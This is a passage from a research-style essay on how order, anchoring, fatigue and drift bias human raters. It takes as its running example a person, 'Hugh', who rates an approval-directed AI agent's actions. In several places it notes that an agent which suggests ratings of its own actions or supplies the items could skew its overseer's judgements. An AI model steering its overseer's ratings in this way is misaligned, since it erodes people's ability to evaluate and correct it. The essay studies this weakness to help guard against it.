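which is unchanged if A and B swap places. The equality therefore holds for any beliefs and any pair of questions, with nothing to adjust to make it fit. It does assume that nothing new reaches the person between the questions except their own first answer.

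Wang and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments and found that it held well. They argued that no known cognitive constraint would produce it. *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* (Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder, 2018) later showed that several simple models based on ordinary probability can produce it. *Invariants in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Costello and Watts, 2018) derived the equality from a model in which people follow the ordinary rules of probability but with random noise.

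The equality can arise without anything quantum. Suppose everyone has a settled opinion on both questions, but a fraction *c* of people, chosen at random, repeat their first answer when they reach the second question. If a share *p* of people hold matching opinions, the share who give matching answers is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p* in either order. Yet each question's result moves towards the other's when it comes second, as Clinton's and Gore's did. So although the equality is good evidence about the shape of order effects in polls, it is poor evidence about their cause. It also covers only questions with two possible answers, so it does not apply to the ratings of Push and Switch, which had seven. The philosophers and their colleagues were far more likely to give those two cases the same rating in one order than in the other.

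### Labelling text and emotion

Developers of AI systems rely on large numbers of human labels, often from online workers who judge one item after another. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether a worker's last label helped to predict the next one after accounting for expert labels. Workers decided whether one sentence followed from another in one task, and which of two events happened first in a second. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, choosing one of the two labels lowered the odds of choosing it again by about 16% in the first task and 43% in the second. Contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain either result.

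Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite effect. Workers scored how much of the meaning each translation preserved, on a 100-point scale, and a high score slightly raised the next one. For good workers, the coefficient on the previous score was 0.030, against 0.741 for the translation's average score from many workers. For workers who failed the quality checks, the coefficient on the previous score was 0.192, three-quarters of the 0.256 for the average score. Among good workers, the coefficient on the previous score fell from 0.044 in the first third of a session to 0.015 in the last third.

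Averaging scores may not remove even a small effect. Mathur and colleagues found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. The gap was still 0.12 when they averaged fifteen workers' scores, because all fifteen had seen the translations in the same order.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". Across the two labels and five versions of the task, the decline was significant in five of ten cases. Every annotator of a batch saw it in the same order, so the data can't separate fatigue from the influence of particular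 tweets. The order of the questions about a single tweet seems to matter more. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before the one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after.

Not all of this influence is a mistake. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had workers rate the emotion in short clips of people talking about themselves. Some workers heard each speaker's clips in their original order, and others heard clips from all the speakers mixed together. Ratings made in the original order were closer to the speakers' ratings of their own feelings. For speakers recorded outside the exam period, workers' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers sounded differed from the speakers'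 own by an average of 1.67 points in the original order and 1.82 in the mixed order. However, the speakers had rated each stretch of talk as a whole, which may have favoured workers who heard it that way. Workers who heard the clips in order also agreed with one another slightly less. If Hugh is rating the fifth step of a plan, he probably should remember the first four, and an approval function that removes all effects of history would remove that context too.

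Some tests find no significant carryover, including one by Mathur and colleagues of good workers' emotion ratings of news headlines. However, that test had only 1,000 ratings per emotion, which made an effect harder to detect. Workers also gave six other ratings between one rating of, say, anger and the next, which gave carryover less chance to occur.

Vitali and Banaji (2026) also report null results in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, which reanalyses human data that Cao and colleagues published in 2019. In one experiment, 348 people were told that a man and a woman were an airline's pilot and flight attendant, but not which was which. They estimated how likely each was to be the pilot and how often people in each job talk to air traffic control. The order of the two kinds of estimate made no difference. Nor did it matter whether people read about a man or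 a woman first before judging somebody else's reasoning about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. But in an experiment nearly identical to the pilot one, with 294 people and a doctor and a nurse, the order of the estimates did have a significant effect (a rank correlation of 0.33, medium-sized by convention). The two language models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed larger order effects than people did in that experiment, so using such a model to predict Hugh's answers could add a second source of history dependence.

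### Which tasks are vulnerable

Order can affect judgements even when there is a correct answer, as it did for the dot gaps and for the workers deciding which of two events came first. It tends to matter more when the item itself, as the person perceives it, doesn't firmly settle the response. A gap has a definite length, but someone looking at it can't easily tell a 6 from a 7. Most people are surer that pushing the hiker is wrong than they are about the switch, and judgements of Switch are the ones that change with order. Moderate judges are more affected than judges who nearly always grant or nearly always refuse, and careless translation raters, who pay little attention to the translation, are more influenced by their last score.

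Similarity and timing also matter. Chen and colleagues found stronger dependence between cases that were alike or close together, and the headline raters showed none when their ratings of any one emotion were well spaced. Similarity may also affect whether a later judgement moves toward the earlier one (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). People may try to answer two versions of one dilemma consistently, which produces assimilation, but a hotel towel and a poisoned dog are so different that the first serves only as a standard for judging the second. This is a plausible reading of a few studies, not an established rule. It doesn't explain why estimates about a doctor and a nurse depend on order when estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant don't.

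An approval-directed agent would make Hugh vulnerable on nearly all these counts. It would ask him to rate variants of the same plan, one straight after another, with nobody to tell him the correct rating. Once the plainly bad options were gone, he would find the rest hard to tell apart, and a carryover of a tenth of a point could decide which one the agent carries out.

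## Anchoring when people rate the outputs of AI models

People who rate the output of an AI model usually see more than the output. A typical task begins with instructions and the question or source text that the model received. Some tasks add a reference, which is an expert-written answer that the rater uses as a standard. Others add a machine-suggested label, which the rater can confirm or correct. The rater then sees the output, or two outputs to compare. After entering a judgement, the rater may be able to revise it.

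A reference answer, a suggested label, the first answer in a pair or the rater's own first score can act as an anchor. A reference can lead raters to give a good answer a lower rating because it uses different words. A suggested label can lead them to look for reasons to agree with it and to miss what the machine missed. Raters can also judge the second answer in a pair by the standard of the first, and when they revise a score, they can stay too close to their original one. References and suggested labels come with the item, so shuffling the order of the items doesn't remove their effects.

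### When an anchor helps

Suppose Hugh is rating a long medical answer, and a checking program points out a wrong dose that he would have overlooked. His rating falls, as it should. If the program instead flags a harmless phrase at random and his rating still falls, the flag is an anchor that carries no information and only biases him. His rating moves towards the anchor in both cases, so to tell whether an anchor informed him or only biased him, we also need to know whether his ratings became more accurate.

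Write *m* for Hugh's own impression, *a* for the suggested rating and *w* for the weight he gives the suggestion:

R = (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*.

Suppose the errors in Hugh's impressions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the program's errors have one of 1 point, and the two are uncorrelated. The best weight on the program's suggestion is then 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8, which reduces the standard deviation of Hugh's error from 2 to √(0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1), or about 0.9. If the suggestion is random, the best weight is 0.

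An anchor that makes every rater more accurate can still make their average less accurate. The average of 25 independent raters like Hugh has an error of 2/√25 = 0.4. If all 25 see the same suggestion and give it a weight of 0.8, they all share the program's mistakes, and the error of their average rises to √(0.2² × 4/25 + 0.8²), or about 0.8. With these numbers, the suggestion makes the average worse for any group of more than six raters.

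This calculation assumes that a correct rating exists. For many questions of approval, the closest thing to one is the rating Hugh would give after carefully checking everything himself, so an anchor helps if it brings his quick rating closer to that.

### The dispute over reference translations

Many people who judge machine translations can't read the original language, so researchers often give them a human translation and ask how much of its meaning the machine translation preserves. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, suspected that this favours machine translations that happen to resemble the human one.

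Twenty English speakers each rated the same machine translations of 100 Chinese sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Each sentence also had four professional human translations. The raters were split into four groups of five, and each group had a different set of human translations as its reference. The groups' average ratings were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Pairs of raters with the same reference agreed slightly more often than pairs with different ones. Their average kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.197, compared with 0.163.

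Raters gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average of 3.4 when their reference translation was "But all this is beyond your control", and between 2.0 and 2.8 when they had other references. Fomicheva and Specia saw this as bias towards translations worded like the reference. But one of the groups that gave it 2.0 had the reference "However, not everything is up to you to decide", which means something different, so a rater who noticed the difference was right to give a low score. The researchers also picked sentences whose machine translations resembled some references much more than others, so the effect would probably be smaller for ordinary sentences.

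In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017), Ma, Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no evidence of bias. The original confidence intervals were too narrow, partly because the researchers had resampled pairs of raters incorrectly. After correction, the interval for raters with the same reference overlapped the interval for raters with different references. Ma and colleagues also pointed out that the four groups' averages differed by up to 0.76 points, while the averages of five individual raters with the same reference could differ by as much as 0.97.

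This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the averages of five-person groups should vary much less than those of individual raters. The ranges that Ma and colleagues report imply that individual raters' averages had a standard deviation of about a third of a point. The averages of four groups of five raters would then typically span about 0.3 points by chance, less than half the observed 0.76. So the references probably affected the ratings, but this doesn't show that raters favoured wording similar to the reference, because some of the references may have been worse translations.

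Ma and colleagues then ran their own experiment with the same 100 translations and 70 more from English to Spanish. Professional translators corrected each machine translation, seeing only the original text and the machine's version. Online workers rated every machine translation against an ordinary reference and, in a separate run, against its corrected version. The corrected version differs from the machine's only where the machine went wrong, so workers comparing the two shouldn't mark a translation down for acceptable differences in wording. If workers did mark translations down for such differences when using the ordinary reference, some translations would score well against the correction and badly against the reference.

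Very few did. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, an automatic measure that counts matching words and phrases, correlated with the scores against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. Two translations stood out as scoring much worse against the ordinary reference. For one, the reference contained a mistake. For the other, the original phrase was ambiguous and the reference gave it a different meaning.

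The studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Fomicheva and Specia asked whether changing the reference changed the ratings, using five raters per reference and sentences chosen to bring out the effect. Ma and colleagues asked whether ratings made with an ordinary reference ranked translations in the wrong order, and they averaged at least fifteen ratings for each translation. A correlation doesn't change when a reference lowers every score by the same amount. Such a shift would matter little when ranking translation systems against the same references, but it could change the behaviour of an agent that acts only when Hugh's approval exceeds a fixed threshold.

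Later researchers have not settled the question. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) cites evidence on both sides, while *REBEAL* (2026) calls references "an active source of bias". Individual cases in the two experiments suggest that a reference with the wrong meaning distorts ratings more than one that only differs in wording.

### Starting from a machine's labels

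A rater can accept a suggested label without judging the output themselves. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in English-to-German translations and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a program using the language model GPT-4 had already marked likely errors. The translators could remove, change or add marks before choosing the score themselves.

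*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested a more subjective task, in which 410 online workers labelled quotes from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five workers judged each of 200 quotes from New York, mostly about health and vaccination, using 20 labels. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions either as text or as highlighted answers. A label counted as the crowd's if at least three of the five workers chose it.

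| Study | Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zouhar and colleagues | Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| | Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| | Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| | Share that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| | Seconds per quote | 54 | 66–79 |

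The translators had good reason to use some of the suggestions, because their scores matched an earlier expert assessment more closely with assistance than without it. They also stayed alert to errors that the program had missed. The researchers inserted broken translations, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and left the damage unmarked. Assisted translators marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted translators. But assisted translators scored the broken version lower than the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unassisted translators.

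The translators' trust in the program also depended on what they had just seen. They accepted 84% of its suggestions in the document before a broken translation and 73% in the document after it. The weight *w* that a person gives an anchor can therefore also depend on history.

Zouhar and colleagues argue that blind acceptance of the program's output doesn't explain why the assisted scores were more consistent, because people alone chose the scores. But they chose them after reading the program's marks, and the average was five points lower than without assistance. The researchers suggest that the marks drew attention to the translations' faults. The correlation between translators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, but shared suggestions can increase agreement whether or not the suggestions are right.

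Translators saved only six seconds per passage, or about 10%. The time per marked error fell more, from 71 to 31 seconds, but this reflects the many marks that the program supplied. Schroeder's workers took longer with suggestions than without, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported understanding the task better, but did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

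Taking a majority vote can magnify the effect of suggestions. Suppose 40% of workers would choose a certain label unaided, and a suggestion raises that to 60%. The chance that at least three out of five choose it rises from 32% to 68%, and the majority label then appears to have the support of several independent people.

The effect on later evaluations can be larger still. Schroeder and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 labelled the quotes by treating the crowd's labels as correct. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had read GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also changed conclusions about the speakers. Unassisted crowds found four quotes in which people said they based vaccine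 decisions on data, compared with 19 when workers had the suggestions.

GPT-4 may have noticed themes that unassisted workers missed, but at least part of the shift seems to have depended on which model made the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions from Llama, a language model from Meta, also produced labels that gave Llama a score of 0.79, up from 0.44, even though the two models' labels matched each other with a score of only 0.62. Experts might resist suggestions more than these workers did, and the researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous task, but approval judgements are often ambiguous too.

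Zouhar and colleagues warn against using their assisted labels to test automatic measures of translation quality. Their program used GPT-4, and both the program and the translators it assisted ranked a system built on GPT-4 first. An approval-directed agent that suggested ratings of its own actions to Hugh would create the same problem. His ratings would agree with the agent's suggestions more often, which could look like evidence that the agent had learned what he approves of.

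Hugh could try reading the item before he sees the suggestion. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026), a preprint, reports that this order weakens anchoring. Its 289 participants estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and saw a misleading number either before or after some background information. Their estimates moved closer to the number when it came first.

However, the reported size of the effect is unreliable. On the study's index, where lower values mean stronger anchoring, the means were 0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23. The difference of 0.17 is about 0.8 times the pooled standard deviation of 0.216, but the preprint gives 0.52. The researchers had predicted a value between 0.35 and 0.55, a range that includes the printed figure but not the recalculated one. The direction of the effect may still be right, but making general-knowledge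 estimates is very different from rating AI outputs.

### The first answer in a pair

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. This avoids some problems with rating scales, but the rater still has to read one answer first. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) looked for order effects in such comparisons in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes an answer based on documents that a search system has found.

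Online workers compared answers written by people and by GPT-4o. Five workers judged each pair by answering seven questions about matters such as coherence, depth and overall quality. The study used 1,352 items, including 377 pairs in both orders.

If order affected the choices, workers who saw a pair in the same order should have agreed more than workers who saw it in different orders. Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the 377 pairs, average alpha was 0.18 in one order, 0.20 in the other, and 0.18 with both orders combined. To look for effects across the questionnaire, they compared each worker's first seven items with the rest, using all 1,352. Alpha was 0.19 for the earlier items and 0.20 for the later ones. They concluded that the judgements were robust to order.

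This test could easily miss a substantial preference for the first answer. If 70% of workers would prefer the better answer in each pair regardless of order, alpha would be 0.16, close to the study's figures. If being first then added 10 percentage points to each answer's share, the first answer would win 60% of all comparisons, but alpha would be about 0.167 in each order and 0.156 for the two combined. That gap of 0.01 is no larger than the gaps in the study. Counting how often the first answer won would be a much more direct test. The comparison of early and late items has a similar weakness, because workers could agree equally well throughout even if they all became stricter or were influenced by the previous pair.

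Few studies have directly tested for anchoring in the human preference data that developers use to train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, so any consistent bias in those preferences can affect the model's behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit this data for the effects of raters' working conditions, but describes bias from those conditions only as "plausible and testable".

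Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report results from two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes are large, but they don't measure anchoring, because inconsistency can have many causes. Some raters may have had no real opinion, and others may have understood the question differently.

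### The rater's own first score

A rater who learns something new after giving a score may not revise it enough. Scientists often suspect this of peer reviewers, who seldom change their scores much after authors reply, but the replies may also be unconvincing. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that aimed to separate the two explanations by giving reviewers new information that clearly improved the paper under review.

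The 108 participants held or were working towards a PhD and had recently published in a field related to computer science. Each reviewed a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the graph working properly. The other group saw only a frozen frame, in which the proposed method barely improved on the existing one. After this group had scored the paper, the researchers told them that a technical error had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores. Because the researchers blamed a technical error, reviewers had no reason to punish the authors for a mistake.

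The frozen graph lowered the first scores. Liu and colleagues compared the groups by the probability that a random control reviewer's score was higher than a random score from the other group, with ties split evenly, so 0.5 means no difference. For the score on the paper's evaluation, the category most relevant to the graph, the probability was 0.64 before revision and 0.49 afterwards. For the overall score, it fell from 0.59 to 0.50. The revised scores therefore showed no significant sign of anchoring.

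The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on these probabilities is roughly 0.11 either way. That is small enough to rule out that reviewers kept their original scores, but not that they moved only halfway towards the control group's. The reviewers also knew exactly what had gone wrong, so they had an obvious reason to discard their first impression. When Hugh reconsiders an action, he will often have to work out for himself whether a new fact undermines his earlier rating, which the trial didn't test.

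## Fatigue, learning and slow change in the evaluator

Carryover depends on which items came just before the current one. Fatigue, learning and drift depend less on any single item and build up over hours, a session, and months or years. Fatigue should make Hugh's judgement worse and learning should usually improve it, while drift can do either.

| Process | What the state has to store | What changes it | Effect of a night's rest |
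|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | How tired Hugh is | Each judgement adds to it and rest reduces it | Mostly removes it |
| Learning | The standard he applies and how he uses the scale | Seeing and grading items | Leaves it in place, apart from some forgetting |
| Drift | His views on the matters the items raise | Mostly events outside the rating sessions | None |

In principle, a list of the items and ratings is enough to work out what Hugh has learnt from rating. To work out how tired he is, we also need to know when he made each judgement and when he rested. Drift depends mostly on *z*, the outside events that the list leaves out.

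Fatigue doesn't have to change what Hugh would think of an action if he considered it properly. When thinking becomes an effort, he may do less of it and give something closer to his usual rating. Write *m* for the rating he would give when rested, *d* for his usual rating and *q* for his tiredness, from 0 to 1:

R = (1 − *q*)*m* + *qd*.

Suppose the evaluator's usual rating is 5, and when rested he would give two actions a 9 and a 3. At *q* = ½ he gives them a 7 and a 4. He still prefers the first action, but an agent that acts only on ratings of 8 or higher will now do nothing.

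### The parole-board dispute

The best-known evidence that tired people fall back on a default comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks split the day into three sessions. The share of cases that prisoners won fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after each break.

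Most of the cases were requests for parole, and a refusal leaves the prisoner where he is. The researchers suggested that judges worn down by repeated decisions choose the status quo because it is easier. Favourable rulings did take longer, at 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. But a break gives a judge food, rest and perhaps a better mood together, so we can't tell from the data which of these belongs in the judge's state.

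The argument also assumes that prisoners heard late in a session had cases as good as those heard early. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned this. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 hearing days, and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three attorneys and a judge. According to Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole.

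Suppose 60% of prisoners with lawyers succeed and 20% of those without. If the judge hears everyone with a lawyer first, the success rate falls from 60% to 20% during the session, even though the judge hasn't changed. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for lawyers, but as Glöckner points out, they didn't report whether it was still as steep.

Glöckner also found a way for the decline to appear when the order is random. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, grants 36% of requests, and has about an hour per session. If the next case looks too long for the time left, the judge takes the break early and hears that case afterwards. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings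 among the cases the judge can still hear is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The postponed cases then open the next session, which pushes its success rate above 36%.

This requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about it in advance. When Glöckner's simulated judge stopped only after running over time, the decline disappeared. It returned, at about 15 points, when he let successive rulings correlate slightly and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had. The case that runs over time is more often a favourable one, so dropping the last cases removes a disproportionate number of favourable rulings. He estimated that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. It couldn't easily explain the high success rate first thing in the morning,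 when there was no earlier session that day to postpone cases from.

Newer data make it harder to dismiss the decline altogether. In the discussion paper *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from 60% to around 30% during a session, about half the original drop. They included the end-of-session cases that the 2011 analysis left out, which may explain part of the difference. They report that neither lawyers nor planned session lengths account for the pattern. Officials also told them that the prison service set the order of cases at random, which is hard to reconcile with what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard. Two of the 2011 researchers worked on this study, so a test by an unconnected team would still be valuable.

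Meier and colleagues also offer a rare test of whether the late rulings were worse. They treat a prisoner's place in the session as random, and estimate that each extra percentage point in the chance of parole lowers the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If they are right, the late refusals increased reoffending. The estimate implies, however, that parole cut the chance of return by 60 points for prisoners whose release depended on when they appeared, while only 50% of the prisoners who served their full terms returned. Those affected may have been unusually likely to reoffend, but the estimate may also be too high, perhaps because the order was less random than the researchers assume.

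These boards probably did become harsher during a session, but by much less than the original figures suggest. That still wouldn't show that fatigue was the cause.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for fatigue among nurses at a Swedish telephone advice service. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". The order of cases is much less of a problem here because calls reach the nurses in a nearly random order. The researchers fixed their analysis plan, and a journal accepted it, before they had access to the data.

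The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of call, and that they would play safe by rating calls as more urgent. One test compared morning-shift and afternoon-shift nurses in the early afternoon, when the shifts overlap. By then the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same pool. The other test compared busy runs of calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

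All four tests favoured no effect, by more than 22 to 1. In the comparison of shifts, tired nurses had 7% higher odds of choosing their usual rating and rated urgency 0.05 standard deviations higher. In the comparison around breaks, both differences were the opposite of what was predicted. The dataset had 231,076 calls, but each test used only those that allowed a fair comparison, between 2,779 and 9,648 of them.

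The ratio of 22 to 1 overstates the evidence against fatigue. It comes from the effect of shift on urgency, where the estimate was 0.071 levels with a standard error of 0.038, which is in the predicted direction and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ratio favours no effect because the researchers represented the fatigue hypothesis as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 levels, on a scale that has only five. That distribution gives so much probability to very large effects that it gives little to small ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2 levels, the same estimate would favour fatigue by about 2 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way.

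Andersson and colleagues had planned to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, half the size of the effect that earlier research had reported at an orthopaedic clinic. Their 95% interval for the effect of shift on urgency ratings runs from about 0 to 0.1. Most of a working day on the telephone therefore seems to have changed these nurses' average rating little, if at all.

A researcher could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same records. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring a nurse at midnight probably have different problems from people who ring at eight in the morning, so the increase may not reflect fatigue.

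However, nobody checked whether the nurses' ratings were right. A tired nurse who rated some calls too high and others too low could make more mistakes while keeping the same average. Earnings forecasts can be checked against the actual earnings once they are known. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes research on 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, who were less accurate when they issued many in a day. But those may also be the days when many companies publish results and analysts have less time for each, so this is weak evidence of fatigue too.

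### How many judgements people can make

People who rate AI outputs often work for much less than a full shift. In the study by Gienapp and colleagues, workers took an average of 25 minutes to judge 15 pairs of answers on seven questions each, a total of 105 judgements. The researchers rejected questionnaires finished in under ten minutes, which excludes people who rush throughout but not someone who reads ten pairs carefully and skims the last five.

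Survey researchers have tested long series of choices more directly. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose repeatedly between two profiles that differed in several features. Satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer without much thought, increased only slightly as people made more choices. The researchers concluded that people could make dozens of such choices without a substantial loss of quality.

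Quality can also remain steady over weeks and months. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed online workers who repeated the same kinds of small task, such as describing images. Individual workers' quality stayed very stable, and their first few tasks were enough to predict it. Changing the quality required for acceptance didn't change how well people worked, but those who fell below the requirement tended to leave. Anyone tracking only average quality could mistake these departures for improvement in the workers, much as the absence of long cases in Glöckner's simulation can be mistaken for harshness.

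An evaluator's standard of approval can change while their accuracy stays the same. For example, a worker could describe photographs correctly for a year while becoming steadily less tolerant of rude answers.

### Learning what to look for

On his first item, Hugh has to guess what the rest will be like. If he gives a mediocre answer an 8 and much better answers follow, he has only 9 and 10 left for them, so he starts giving mediocre answers a 6. The comparing rater from Section 2 makes a similar adjustment through its running mean. Each new item moves the mean less than the one before, so the rater's use of the scale gradually settles. This may partly explain why the good translation raters studied by Mathur and colleagues were less influenced by their previous score late in a session than early on.

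Hugh also learns which faults matter to him. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this among people developing criteria for judging the outputs of language models. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written the complete list beforehand. The researchers called this "criteria drift". Here it counts as learning, because it comes from the items themselves and can happen within one session.

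A simple version of such a rater starts from 10 and deducts points for every fault on a list K:

R = 10 − Σ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*x*), summed over the faults *k* in K.

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is 1 if item *x* has fault *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₖ is the penalty for that fault. The state is the list of faults and their penalties, and it changes whenever Hugh notices a fault that he hadn't thought of before.

Suppose one answer in five cites a source that doesn't exist. Hugh first notices this at the fortieth answer and deducts 3 points for it from then on. His average rating falls by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, although the answers are no worse. If an old AI model wrote the first forty answers and a new one wrote the rest, the new model would appear 0.6 points worse. Regrading the first forty answers by the new standard would remove the difference.

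### Whether to keep the early or the late rating

Suppose Hugh gave an answer a 7 in the morning but would give it a 4 by the afternoon. The obvious argument for the 4 is that he knows more by then. A teacher who discovers halfway through a pile of essays that several students copied the same passage goes back and re-marks the first half with that in mind. If approval means what Hugh would think after proper reflection, grading a hundred answers may be a better form of reflection than studying one of them for an hour.

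The argument for the 7 is that Hugh's afternoon standard depends on the batch he happened to see. A different batch might have taught him to care about tone but not sources. The morning rating may also be closer to how an ordinary user would react, since users don't usually read a hundred answers in a row. By the hundredth, Hugh may dislike a polite opening phrase because he is sick of it, while someone who sees it once doesn't mind it. And if the agent supplies the batch, it helps determine the standard by which Hugh will judge it.

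The important question is whether Hugh would have reached the same standard from other examples. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of raters different batches and then the same final set of items. If both groups mark down the same faults, the batches probably just helped them notice what they already cared about. If the groups apply different standards, their late ratings depend on history at least as much as their early ones might.

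For a single item, the late rating is better when Hugh can point to a fault in the item that he missed in the morning, such as the invented source. If he has only become harsher in general and can't say what was wrong with his earlier rating, there is no good reason to prefer the 4, and rating the item afresh the next day would be more useful than either number.

### When a second rating differs from the first

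Drift is hard to study because researchers seldom ask people to judge the same item again after a long gap. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) did this with hate speech labels in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability in Hate Speech Labelling*. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels less than users of such data usually assume.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts had three annotators score 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of the annotators scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at only 0.579 and 0.419. They recognised some of the texts but said they didn't remember how they had scored them.

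This change over four months may be overstated, because 220 of the 250 texts were not typical. The researchers chose them because one annotator's score had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. Such a gap is more likely when an annotator's score was unusually high or low for a passing reason. For example, an annotator whose settled view of a text is 60 might give it 90 one evening while the others average 30. The text gets into the second round because of that 90. When she scores it 60 four months later, she appears to have changed her mind by 30 points.

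The two annotators' scores fit this explanation. On the 250 texts, their first scores correlated at no more than 0.24. Their second scores correlated at 0.678, close to the 0.627 for the whole dataset. If the annotators had firmly disagreed about these texts, they should have disagreed again. Most of the disagreement vanished, so much of it was probably temporary.

Carryover between texts may have contributed. One annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row they had perhaps started looking for signs of objectivity, and so scored the next texts lower. Gailit and colleagues showed each annotator the texts in a different random order, so any carryover would have affected different texts for different annotators.

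Even a rater with no memory of earlier sessions can give a different answer the second time. The researchers had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, score all 1,000 texts three times. The three sets of scores correlated at about 0.98, but the scores for 146 texts differed by more than 10 points, and those for a short folk legend differed by 40. The model hadn't changed between runs, so these differences were noise.

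Write D for the change in a rating due to drift, L for the change due to learning, C for carryover and *e* for noise. If Hugh is equally rested both times, the difference between his two ratings of one item is

R₂ − R₁ = D + L + (C₂ − C₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁).

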